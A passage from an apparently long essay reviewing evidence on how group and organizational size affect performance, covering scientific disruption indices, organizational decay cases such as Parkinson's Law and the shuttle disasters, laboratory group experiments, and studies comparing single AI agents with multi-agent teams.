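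In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026), Huang and Xie analyzed about 60 million publications and found that larger teams cite more references. A longer list makes later authors more likely to happen to cite one of the same papers, which lowers a paper's disruption score even if the work is just as original. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single authors, disruption rose with team size instead of falling.

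This correction may go too far. In another 2025 paper, *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and its Most Cited Reference*, Lin, Li and Wu showed that the index mainly reflects whether a paper displaces the most-cited work in its reference list. Randomly cutting a list of 40 references to 10 has a 75% chance of removing that work, which makes the paper look more disruptive than it is. An author who chose only ten references would probably have kept the most-cited one. Huang and Xie themselves say that the deletions change which references remain and do not identify a causal effect.

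They also proposed a new index, which scores a paper against each of its references separately and averages the results. It distinguished prize-winning papers from ordinary ones better than the old index did. It also rose with team size in all four scientific domains and in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month, in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, that the new index can hardly detect development. Their examples include a Nobel Prize-winning paper from 1995, in which physicists produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of matter, from sodium atoms. Another group had just done this with rubidium. The old index gives the sodium paper −0.55, which fits work that extended an earlier discovery, while the new one gives it +0.61. Of 107 Nobel papers that the old index classes as developing earlier work, the new index classes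 106 as disruptive.

Little-cited references raise a study's score for an arithmetic reason. Suppose 1,000 later papers cite a study, and one of its references has only 100 citations in total. At most 100 papers can cite both, so the study's score against that reference cannot be lower than 0.8. Most reference lists contain many little-cited papers, which pull the average up. The effect is strongest for highly cited studies. Nobel-winning papers are usually highly cited, which could explain much of the new index's success at identifying them. Papers by large teams also tend to receive more citations, so the new index may partly be measuring their popularity.

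Lin, Yang and Wu then compared papers with the same number of references (20, 30 or 40). Teams were still more likely than single authors to produce papers in the most developmental 5%, especially teams of ten or more. This supports the 2019 conclusion that large teams develop existing ideas, but it doesn't test the conclusion that small teams are more likely to produce highly disruptive work.

The best support for that half is an earlier paper, *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025), which reports that disruption still falls as team size grows after adjusting for reference length, citations and time. But in Huang and Xie's data, among papers with equally long reference lists, the differences between team sizes are small compared with the effect of list length. Large teams probably do tend to develop existing ideas, though less than the original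 averages suggested. As with the software studies, much of the apparent effect of size depended on how researchers measured output.

Neither index measures how difficult the work is, so neither can show whether teams make harder work possible. The sodium experiment developed an existing result, yet it produced a condensate more than a hundred times larger than the first and led to a Nobel Prize.

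Huang and Xie found that Nobel-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same field and decade. A few huge collaborations can distort such an average, since in a sample of 500 papers, one with 1,000 authors raises it by about two. Ambitious experiments also attract more money and staff, so some of these teams may have been large because their leaders already had a promising idea.

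## Evidence on how organizations decay

An institution's age may affect its performance as much as its size does. *Organizational decay* is a lasting fall in an institution's ability to do its task while its staff and budget persist or grow. Different writers have blamed ambitious officials, timid managers, familiar dangers, interest groups and departing experts.

An organization can get worse results without decaying. Suppose a fire service took eight minutes to reach a fire in 1990 and takes twelve today. It has decayed only if it has lost ability, perhaps because experienced drivers retired and nobody trained their successors. But it may instead have changed its goals and moved crews into fire prevention, or traffic may have become heavier. Similarly, when scientists left Los Alamos after the war, the laboratory had already achieved its original goal, so their departure alone does not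 show decay.

### Administrative growth

*Parkinson's Law* (Parkinson, 1955), the most famous account of decay, is partly a joke. It proposes that the number of officials in a department is unrelated to the amount of work. An overworked official, A, could share the work with an equal, B, but B would then compete with A for promotion. So A asks for two subordinates, C and D, who will keep each other in order because each fears the other's promotion. When C and D feel overworked, each gets two assistants, and seven people now do what one did. All seven are busy passing drafts around and rewriting them, and A finally sends the same reply A would have written alone.

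The evidence came mainly from the British navy. Between 1914 and 1928 the number of large warships in service fell from 62 to 20 and the number of officers and sailors from 146,000 to 100,000. Over the same period, the number of officials at the Admiralty, the ministry that ran the navy, rose from 2,000 to 3,569.

These figures compare only two years, with a world war between them. The officials' work may also have grown, since the navy now had to deal with aircraft and more submarines. Parkinson replied that technical change should have added mostly technical staff, yet the number of dockyard officials and clerks rose by only 40%, half as fast as in the ministry. This is a fair objection to the idea that new technology explains all the growth. But the number of ships is a poor measure of office work, because a navy that has just discharged tens of thousands of men still has to deal with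 their records and pensions.

Parkinson's other example was the Colonial Office, which grew from 372 officials in 1935 to 1,661 in 1954 while the empire shrank. But Britain began spending much more on developing its colonies in the 1940s, so here too the work may have increased.

Parkinson's law fails as a general rule. It predicts that a department's staff will grow by between 5.17% and 6.56% a year in peacetime, however much work it has. At about 5.75% a year, staff would nearly triple in 19 years. Between 1914 and about 1933, British central government expanded enormously for the war and then contracted, ending with no more employees than it had at the start and only somewhat more civilians. Governments can therefore shed staff, although individual ministries may still have grown as Parkinson described, since many of those civilians were not administrators.

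*Parkinson's Law Quantified* (2008) turns the idea into equations that track promoted staff and their subordinates and give the growth rate of the whole organization. The model shows what would happen if officials behaved like A, but doesn't test whether they do.

Parkinson's mechanism depends on ambition and rivalry. An official would have no reason to prefer two subordinates to one colleague if he did not want promotion or did not fear a competitor.

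### Rewards for pleasing superiors

Careers can also affect how managers use the staff they have. For *Moral Mazes* (1988), the sociologist Robert Jackall interviewed managers at every level of two industrial firms and a large public relations agency. A former vice-president told him that what is right in a corporation is "what the guy above you wants from you." In *Moral Mazes Redux* (2009), Jackall described fieldwork in 13 large organizations, including government bodies.

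In the firms Jackall studied, a manager's prospects depended heavily on a more senior patron's favor. Superiors took credit for successes and left details to subordinates, partly to avoid knowing too much. Jackall describes a boss who asks a subordinate for his best thinking on a problem and then keeps replying that he can do better. The subordinate eventually works out the solution the boss wanted all along, and the boss never has to learn what harm it will do.

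This habit makes it hard to learn from failure. In one case, a manufacturing process worked on an experimental scale but failed in production, costing the company about $50 million. The researchers blamed the engineers' execution, and the engineers blamed the researchers' ideas, in what Jackall calls a "circle of blame". The company needed to know who was right before it tried anything similar, but everyone who could have explained the failure had a reason to protect themselves.

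Interviews are a good way to learn how managers think they get promoted. But Jackall did not compare the performance of the firms he studied with that of firms run differently, or measure whether the firms he studied were getting worse, so his work is better evidence of a constant agency problem than of decay. That problem would become decay if managers who rose by pleasing their superiors promoted others like themselves, leaving fewer people in each generation willing to report bad news. This is plausible, but showing it would require following the same firms for decades.

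The human features here are fear of superiors and careers that depend on a few people's opinions.

### Gradual acceptance of warning signs

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. Hot gas had damaged these seals on earlier flights, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching in the cold weather. Most people concluded that NASA's managers had been under pressure and knowingly taken a gamble.

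The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find misconduct, which she defined as breaking rules, behind NASA's decision to launch Challenger. She spent most of a decade in the archives, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Psych Safety, a website, summarizes the conclusion of her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) as that nobody broke the rules or knowingly gambled with lives, and that the managers made a disastrous decision by following NASA's normal procedures.

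Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance*. The shuttle's design did not allow for any damage to the seals. When damage first appeared, engineers studied it, decided the joint could tolerate it and tried repairs such as heat-resistant putty. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that these repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning safely. Each review then compared new damage with the damage NASA had already accepted, not with the original design. If each review accepts damage 10% worse than the last, the limit after ten reviews is 2.6 times as high, even though nobody decided to raise it that much.

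A run of safe flights was also much weaker evidence of safety than it appeared. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle launch. If every launch had a 4% chance of disaster, the first 24 would all succeed about 38% of the time.

In February 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and struck the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found the same pattern. The design did not allow for foam strikes either, but NASA had come to treat them as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit a booster. Managers gave this incident a lower status than earlier ones, then postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's flight.

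While Columbia was in orbit, engineers wanted the Defense Department to photograph the damage. Managers cancelled the first request because it had not gone through the proper channels. They then asked the engineers to show that the pictures were necessary, which was difficult without the pictures. The engineers reported that their analysis was incomplete and uncertain, but another manager's short verbal summary of their presentation left out those doubts. This was upward control loss, as with the reports from Indian health centers in the smallpox campaign.

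The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA managers had undone the many changes the agency made after Challenger. They had moved more work to contractors while cutting the staff who oversaw them, and had reduced the safety staff on the assumption that contractors would take over their duties. This is the best evidence of decay among the cases here, because the same agency corrected a fault and then undid the correction within 17 years.

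The accidents alone don't show that the shuttle became more dangerous. NASA lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, or about 1.8%. If the risk had been 1.8% on every flight, there would still have been about a one-in-five chance that all 87 flights between the accidents would return safely. The long safe period is therefore only weak evidence that the shuttle had become safer.

NASA's goals and environment had also changed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that cost and schedule had become as important as safety, and that the White House and Congress had approved ambitious plans and then restricted the money for them. The board noted that NASA was once reputed to have the best safety engineering in the world. But the agency lost three astronauts in a launch pad fire in 1967, so its earlier safety record was flawed too. Vaughan worked with the board's staff, so its report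 is not fully independent confirmation of her theory.

Normalization depends on people getting used to a repeated signal and on their limited memory, because they compare a problem with the last one they saw and forget why the original standard was stricter. Fear of superiors makes normalization harder to reverse. On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's managers voted without the engineers and withdrew the company's advice to wait. When a NASA official asked whether anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke. Some engineers later testified that their managers' authority had intimidated them.

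### Interest groups

Managers at NASA and Thiokol mostly wanted the shuttle to succeed, even when they ignored warnings. The economist Mancur Olson studied groups that want a larger share for themselves, such as cartels, professional associations and trade unions. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), he argued that stable countries decline because they accumulate these groups, which he called distributional coalitions.

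Suppose the members of a coalition earn 1% of a country's income. They are considering a rule that would gain them $1 million but cost the country as a whole $90 million. If everyone bears that cost in proportion to income, the coalition's share is $900,000, so its members still come out ahead. A coalition that earned half the country's income would bear $45 million of the cost and would oppose the rule.

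Such groups take a long time to form, because each potential member would rather let others do the organizing. Olson therefore expected them to accumulate for as long as a country avoids revolution or invasion. Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021) reports his conclusion that coalitions have so much to bargain over that they decide more slowly than the people and firms in them. A country with many coalitions would therefore adapt more slowly.

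Economists and political scientists have tested Olson's theory many times. *Explaining the Rain* (Heckelman 2007) reviewed more than 50 of these studies and found that most, though not all, supported it. For example, *Political Institutions, Public Policy and Economic Growth* (Lane and Ersson 1986) found the pattern he predicted among the rich countries of the OECD.

Comparing countries in this way is hard because a country that has lost a war can grow quickly just by rebuilding. Long-stable countries are also often richer, and may grow slowly because they have fewer methods left to copy from others. American states are more alike, so comparing them removes some of these differences. In *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in With Age?* (1988), Oates and Wallis used state data from across the twentieth century and found no convincing evidence that older states grow more slowly. Only one version of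 their analysis supported Olson.

Olson wrote about countries, but departments in a company can behave the same way when they defend their own budgets even when this hurts the company. His argument requires rival groups with separate interests, and members who stay long enough to organize. Replacing people more often might therefore prevent this kind of decay, but the organization could also lose what the people who leave know.

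### Learning and forgetting

Organizations often improve with practice. Engineers describe this with a *learning curve*, which relates the cost or quality of each new unit to the number already made. On a typical curve, the labor needed for each unit falls by a fixed percentage every time total output doubles. If the fall is 20%, the two-hundredth airplane takes 80% as many hours as the hundredth.

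*Learning by Doing* (Picker, 2012) reports that the average defect rate at one car plant halved with every tenfold increase in the total number of cars built, or fell about 19% with each doubling. Jovanovic (1995) reports improvements ranging from a few percent in some individual work to tenfold in assembling aircraft bodies, though part of the gain comes from training and new equipment. Some organizations learn quickly and others hardly at all, according to *Learning Curves in Manufacturing* (Argote, 1990).

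American shipyards in the Second World War are the classic example of learning in organizations. The first Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, took more than six months to build, but by late 1943 one took about thirty days. Thompson (2001) showed in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* that estimates of learning change once they account for the yards' investment in equipment. The yards also achieved part of the gain by building worse ships.

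If organizations gain skill by producing things, they may lose it when they stop. Economists model this by assuming that a fraction of past experience disappears every month. If a plant keeps 96% of its experience from one month to the next and builds nothing for a year, it has 0.96^12, or 61%, left. If labor per unit falls 20% with each doubling of experience, the plant would then need about 17% more labor for each unit than before the break.

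The economist Lanier Benkard used a model of this kind in 2000 to explain why Lockheed's L-1011 airliner became more expensive to build after production slowed. Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski proposed simpler explanations. Clement (2011) reports in *Is forgetting a problem?* that they compared costs before and after strikes at Lockheed and at McDonnell Douglas, which built the MD-80 airliner. Costs rose slightly and soon returned to normal. When they added strikes and parts shortages to their model, forgetting explained much less of the increase.

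Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked at McDonnell Douglas, so they knew what had gone wrong on its assembly line. But they had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and had to use a substitute. Strikes are also a mild test of forgetting, because supervisors kept working and most strikers presumably came back. A company that cuts production for years may lose both groups permanently.

The shipyards provide weaker evidence of forgetting than economists once thought. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, rechecked the original records and found much less forgetting than earlier studies had reported, and possibly none.

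David and Brachet (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, found substantial forgetting among ambulance companies. People leaving had about twice as large an effect as the loss of skill among those who stayed. In *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, a laboratory study of how individuals forget, people spent four to eight hours learning tasks that included assembling and taking apart a mechanical apparatus, then repeated them up to 114 days later. The researchers suggest that forgetting may be considerable for procedures, such as operating a computer, but negligible for continuous physical skills, such as riding a bicycle.

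The difference between ambulances and factories may depend on where the knowledge is stored. When the car plant added a second shift, its new workers started with fewer defects than the first shift had at its start, and absences had little effect on quality. Picker concludes that much of what the plant learned was soon built into its equipment and procedures. An ambulance crew relies more on what its members remember. This kind of forgetting therefore depends on staff turnover and limited memory, and it matters most where people have not built their knowledge into anything that remains after they leave.

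### Whether older organizations fail more often

Among ordinary businesses, new ones fail more often than old ones, the opposite of what one might expect if decay were common and severe. In the United States, about a fifth of new business establishments close within a year, half within five years and two thirds within ten. The annual chance of closing therefore falls from about 20% at first to about 8% between the fifth and tenth years. In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe called this pattern the liability of newness. New organizations have to teach people unfamiliar roles, and they have fewer established relationships with customers and suppliers.

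But the failure rate can drop even if no firm improves. Suppose half of all new firms are weak, with a 30% chance of failing each year, and half are strong, with a 5% chance. In the first year, 17.5% of them fail. After five years most of the weak firms have gone, so about 9.5% of the survivors fail in the sixth year.

The advantage of age is much less clear among established organizations. In a 2015 study of more than 25,000 North American public companies, Madeleine Daepp and colleagues found that a company's chance of disappearing in the next year hardly depended on its age, though many of these companies disappeared through mergers rather than bankruptcy. David Barron, Elizabeth West and Michael Hannan found in a 1994 study of New York credit unions that older ones were more likely to fail than younger ones of the same size. Old organizations may therefore often survive because they have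 grown large, and their size may hide some decay.

Failure rates are an indirect measure of decay. A company that can no longer do its work will usually run out of money, but a ministry in the same state may keep its budget for decades. The organizations most prone to decay may therefore be the least likely to appear in data on failures.

### The human features involved

The proposed mechanisms depend on different features of people and should be weaker where those features are absent.

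| Mechanism | Human features it depends on | Conditions that should weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative growth | Desire for promotion; rivalry between colleagues | Rank and pay do not depend on the number of subordinates |
| Rewards for pleasing superiors | Careers that depend on a few people's opinions; fear of superiors | Someone outside the chain of command judges the work |
| Acceptance of warning signs | Limited memory; growing used to repeated signals; fear of superiors | Reviewers compare each problem with a fixed original standard |
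| Interest groups | Rivalry between groups; long membership | Members gain mainly when the whole organization does well |
| Lost know-how | Staff turnover; limited memory | Equipment and written procedures hold most of the knowledge |

The conditions can conflict. Long-serving members preserve know-how and remember why rules exist, but long service also gives interest groups time to organize. Fixed standards protect an organization from gradually accepting danger, but they can also prevent it from adapting when its task has changed.

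## Laboratory experiments with human groups

Organizations take years to decay, but psychologists can watch a new group waste effort and information within an hour. They can also measure what each member does when working alone.

### Lost effort

The oldest of these experiments is by Max Ringelmann, for whom the Ringelmann effect is named. For decades psychologists knew it only from a short German summary, and some mistook him for a German psychologist. *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986) describes the original article, which Ringelmann published in 1913 using measurements from the 1880s. He mainly wanted to find the best way for workers to push or pull a load, and comparing individuals with groups was secondary.

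According to the German summary, one person pulling a rope exerted an average force of 63 kilograms. Three people together exerted 160 kilograms, or 85% of three times the solo average, and eight exerted 248 kilograms, or 49% of eight times that average. Although the force per person fell as the group grew, eight people could still move a load that needed 200 kilograms of force, which none of them could have moved alone.

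A group may pull with less than its members' combined solo strength because they pull at slightly different moments or because they try less hard. Ringelmann mainly blamed poor coordination. In *The Ringelmann Effect* (1974), Ingham, Levinger and colleagues found a way to separate the two causes. They first repeated Ringelmann's experiment with 102 students. Pairs pulled at 91% of their combined solo strength and groups of three at 82%, close to his results. But the loss then leveled off, and groups of six pulled at 78%.

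They then blindfolded another 36 students and had assistants stand behind each one, grunting and swaying the rope without pulling. Each student pulled alone, so coordination could not affect the result. Students pulled at 90% of their solo strength when they thought they had one partner, and at about 85% when they thought they had two or more. Reduced effort therefore explains most of the loss in the first experiment.

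But students who weren't pulling stood and watched, so someone pulling alone also had the largest audience and may therefore have tried harder. Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, kept the audience the same size. They asked students to shout as loudly as possible while wearing blindfolds and headphones, so nobody could tell who else was shouting. Students who wrongly believed five others were shouting with them made 74% as much noise as they did alone. In real groups of six, the figure was 36%. Of the 64 percentage points lost, 26 came from reduced effort and 38 from poor coordination, which here includes sound waves canceling each other out.

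Latané and his colleagues called the reduced effort *social loafing*. One of their explanations is that nobody could tell how much noise each person had made, so individuals got neither credit nor blame. This is the agency problem on a small scale, and the problem should shrink when someone measures each member's work. They also pointed out that Israel's collective farms got more milk per cow than the country's other farms, so group work does not always lead to loafing.

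### Groups against their best member

Marjorie Shaw's 1932 study tested reasoning rather than pulling or shouting. Three of 21 people working alone solved a puzzle about ferrying people across a river, compared with three of five groups of four. Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon pointed out in 1955 that such results need not mean that people reason better together. If each person has a one-in-seven chance of solving the puzzle, at least one of four people will solve it 46% of the time even if they work separately. Five groups are too few to distinguish 46% from the 60% that Shaw observed.

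Researchers compare real groups with *nominal groups*, the same number of people working separately. A real group that beats the average member of a nominal group may just have listened to its own best member. If it also beats the nominal group's best member, talking to one another probably helped.

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin found that groups usually adopt a correct answer once one member can show the others why it is correct. In a 2006 study, he and his colleagues asked people to work out which of ten letters stood for which digit by proposing equations and seeing the results. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer attempts than the best of an equal number of people working alone. Groups of five did no better than groups of three. The study counted the attempts each solution took, so it doesn't show whether groups could solve codes that no individual could.

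Groups usually don't outperform the best individual on other tasks. In *The Task Space*, researchers gave 20 tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, to 1,231 people working alone, in threes or in sixes. Groups outperformed the average individual in 93% of the conditions but the best individual in only 26%.

Groups did better when members could easily recognize a correct answer and when they could divide the work. For instance, they beat the best individual at making words from letters, where anyone can check a word, but not at writing advertisements, where members could argue about whether an idea was appealing. Similarly, a 1938 study that AI Impacts describes found that groups were better than individuals at solving crossword puzzles but not at making them.

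A group that outperforms its best member may still produce less than the same people would working separately. In *The Task Space*, groups that thought of ways to categorize food produced about 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. But many earlier studies found that people produce more ideas if they work separately and then combine their lists than if they work as a group.

### Harder versions of the same task

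Most laboratory tasks are simple, which may put groups at a disadvantage. Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues tested this in *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (2021) by varying the difficulty of a single task. Participants assigned students to dormitory rooms, trying to give the students rooms they liked while obeying rules such as keeping two students apart. A simple version had six students, four rooms and two rules, and a complex one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. The researchers compared 196 groups of three with 234 individuals, whose skill they had measured beforehand.

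Groups found slightly better solutions than a randomly chosen individual, but at every level of difficulty they did slightly worse than the individual who had scored highest on the earlier tasks. But on the most complex version, groups finished as quickly as the fastest individuals and scored higher for the time they took than any of the comparison individuals.

This is because the groups saved more time finding their best solution as the task became harder. The extra time they then spent trying alternatives and agreeing to stop was about the same at every level. They also failed to submit their best solution 14% of the time, compared with 6% for the highest-scoring individuals, so a simple rule to save the best version would have helped.

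These times are elapsed minutes, so a group of three that only matches the fastest individual uses three times as much labor. The experiment shows that groups can help meet a deadline, but not that they save work. It also gives no evidence that groups can do what the best individuals can't, since the groups tried more solutions without finding better ones.

Whether a group's advantage over individuals grows with difficulty depends on the task. *The Task Space* confirmed that it does for room assignment, using the average individual as the comparison, but found the opposite for Whac-a-Mole, a game of hitting targets as they pop up.

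### Facts that only one member knows

In all these tasks, everyone sees the same problem. But people in an organization usually know different things, and a group should gain most when its members combine what they know. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus tested whether groups do this, using what researchers now call a *hidden profile*, a decision in which members can find the right answer only by pooling facts that each holds alone.

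Suppose a committee of four must choose between two candidates, Adams and Baker. Everyone knows all four of Adams's weaknesses and all four of Baker's strengths. Each member also knows two of Adams's eight strengths and one of Baker's four weaknesses, and no two members know the same ones.

| | Adams's strengths | Adams's weaknesses | Baker's strengths | Baker's weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
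| Known to each member | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Known to the four together | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If all the facts matter equally, every member arrives preferring Baker, although the full set of facts favors Adams. No member can discover this alone, however clever, but the committee can if everyone reports what they know.

Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the facts among the members so that they started out preferring someone else, fewer than a quarter of groups did.

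This happens partly because a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time, but a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. Members who already agree on Baker also have little reason to keep talking.

The result has held up well. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy Lauretta McLeod combined 65 studies covering more than 3,000 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the information.

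This figure overstates how often real committees go wrong, because the experimenters made the shared facts misleading. In ordinary life, the facts everyone knows often support the right choice. The students also didn't know who had which information, whereas a company's managers know whom to ask about costs. But clear roles help only if people realize that the missing information exists. The Mars orbiter's navigators had clear roles but did not know that the spacecraft's own thruster figures existed.

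### A general ability of groups

Groups that share information and divide work better than others might do better at almost everything. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use this pattern to measure general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups.

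In one study, researchers gave 40 groups of three people five tasks, including brainstorming, visual puzzles and planning a shopping trip. They calculated a single score for each group, weighting the tasks to capture as much of the variation between groups as possible. The score captured 43%. Groups with higher scores also did better in a later game of checkers against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52 (1 would be a perfect match). The members' average intelligence did not reliably predict their checkers results. A second study of 152 groups found a similar factor across tasks, but its correlation with the final task, an architectural design problem, was only 0.28.

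Woolley and her colleagues called this factor collective intelligence. Groups scored higher when members took more equal turns speaking and when they were better at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes.

The 43% is less impressive than it sounds, because with five tasks a single factor would account for 20% of the variation even if the tasks had nothing in common. The average correlation between tasks in the first study was 0.28, so a group's result on one task typically accounts for only about 8% of the variation in another.

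Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalyzed six samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many tasks. They also suspected that some groups had barely tried. A group that doesn't try will do badly on every task, which makes scores correlate across tasks even if no general ability underlies them.

Independent researchers have had trouble reproducing the factor. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 14 studies and found that researchers unconnected with Woolley had partly or completely failed in every attempt, while she and her collaborators had always succeeded. In the combined results, collective intelligence correlated at 0.26 with performance on later tasks, and members' average intelligence at only 0.06. But the 0.06 comes from just 366 groups. Three earlier meta-analyses of group performance had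 put the correlation with average intelligence at about 0.28, so it is far from clear that collective intelligence is the better predictor.

In the largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong evidence for a general factor of collective intelligence, which supports Woolley. How members worked together predicted a group's score better than their individual skill did. Woolley was one of the researchers, so the analysis does not answer the complaint about independence. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) used the same 22 studies to argue that collective intelligence has three parts, which they call collective memory, attention and reasoning.

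Some groups probably work together better than others on a range of similar puzzles. *High-performing teams* cites a review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues that found a single factor only for well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles, and several factors for tasks involving planning, conflict or creativity. The factor compares groups only with other groups, so a group could have the highest score and still do worse than its best member would have done alone.

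### Kasparov versus the World

Laboratory groups rarely have more than six members. In 1999 Microsoft organized a much larger group to play chess over the internet against Garry Kasparov, then world champion. Anyone could vote on the group's moves, and more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. They had a day for each move, and the group played the most popular choice. Four strong young players recommended moves. One of them was 15-year-old Irina Krush, who had won the US women's championship. Participants also shared their analysis in an online forum. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

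The World team played far better than its typical voter could have, and Kasparov said he had put more analysis into this game than into any other. The voters did well mainly because they often followed Krush, who combined her own analysis with the best ideas from the forum. The large number of participants helped by giving a few skilled people more ideas to sort through. The number of votes is unlikely to explain the team's success, because most amateurs would miss the best move in a difficult position, and by the jury theorem a larger group is then more likely to choose wrongly.

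The match therefore suggests that having many members can partly make up for their lower skill if the group has a good way to find and check its best ideas, and that extra votes do little. Kasparov's win is weak evidence that numbers can never fully make up the difference. He had the white pieces and so moved first, and he later admitted to reading the World team's forum. Near the end, the organizers failed to post Krush's recommendation in time for one vote. Most importantly, it was a single game, and Kasparov would have won some of the time even against an equally strong opponent.

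### How far the results apply to institutions

Watts, Mao and Suri, in *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, warn that findings from small groups on artificial tasks are hard to apply to realistic settings. One reason is that experiments are short. If three strangers need 20 minutes to work out who should do what, they lose a third of an hour-long experiment, but the same delay would hardly matter to a team that stays together for a year. The gains that Becker and Murphy describe also take time, because people must first learn their specialties. AI Impacts cites a 2015 study in which groups that had worked together before were better at detecting lies than newly formed groups. Earlier research had found newly formed groups no better than individuals.

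An institution such as a company can also keep records, turn a good method into a procedure and teach it to people who were not there when someone discovered it, whereas a laboratory group that forgets its best solution has lost it. Companies choose people for complementary skills, while experimenters usually assign members at random.

The choice of tasks matters even more for the capability ceiling. To compare groups with individuals, experimenters need tasks that individuals can attempt in the time available. This rules out work like building the Hanford plant, where organizations have their clearest advantage. The finding that groups seldom beat their best member therefore applies to problems that one person can hold in mind.

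These differences suggest that experiments underestimate institutions, but others suggest that they overestimate them. Six students in a room have no layers of management to distort their messages and no budgets to defend. They often fail to mention a decisive fact even though they would risk nothing by mentioning it, while a manager in one of the firms Jackall studied might have risked a promotion.

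## Controlled experiments with teams of AI agents

Researchers can compare a team of AI agents with an exact copy of one of its members. They can also change one feature of the team, such as its size, and keep everything else the same. But the results depend on which model they use, and companies release new models every few months, so a finding about the models of 2025 may not hold for later ones.

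### Work that divides and work that does not

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams on six sets of tasks. The nine models used were three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5, three Google models up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet up to 4.5. With five ways of organizing the agents, the study tested 260 combinations of tasks, model and organization. Teams had at most about four agents. A team could take the same total number of steps as a single agent, so each member had fewer steps than an agent working alone.

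In an independent team, the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In a centralized team, a lead agent handed out the work and checked the results. The researchers also tried teams whose members talked directly to one another, with and without a lead agent. The table shows how the first two structures changed the average success rate.

| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Change with an independent team | Change with a centralized team |
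|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Computer administration | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Crafting objects in a game | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

The changes are relative, so +81% means the success rate on financial analysis rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. That work is easy to divide, since one agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the companies' filings and a third considers the effect on their operations. A single agent with the same number of steps looked at each source in turn and covered less.

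All four team structures did worse than a single agent at crafting objects in the game Minecraft, which happens in a fixed order. An agent can make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting the wall. A centralized team gave the recipe to one agent, had a second check an inventory that everyone could already see, and left the only necessary work to a third. Their messages to each other used up steps they needed for the task.

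*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reviews other studies and finds the same pattern. Teams tend to help when agents can work on separate parts at once, and to do harm when each step depends on the last.

Kim and colleagues limited the total number of steps, so the teams' success at financial analysis did not come simply from taking more steps. The result still doesn't show that teams have a higher capability ceiling, since a single agent without that limit might have reached the same score. In the Avalon-M1 experiment, a single agent closed most of the gap with the company when it was allowed to write as much. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that Stanford researchers also attribute most of the apparent benefit of teams to extra computation, though they allow for important exceptions.

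Kim and colleagues also found that teams seldom helped once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. In a later version of the paper, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), they report that this threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94% of the combinations they used to check it. They call it a practical rule for choosing a structure, not a universal principle.

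That caution is sensible. The rule is partly arithmetic, because an agent that succeeds 57% of the time can't improve by 81% without exceeding 100%. The checks also used only 20 tasks for each combination. On software fixes, the best team structure averaged 51.1% and single agents 52.2%, a difference of about two tasks in 160. The threshold also depends on how hard the tasks are for a particular model. As models improve, single agents will succeed more than 45% of the time on more of today's tasks, but people will also give them harder tasks on which a single agent usually fails.

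### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues report that teams whose agents worked independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams, where the lead agent could catch a mistake before passing it on.

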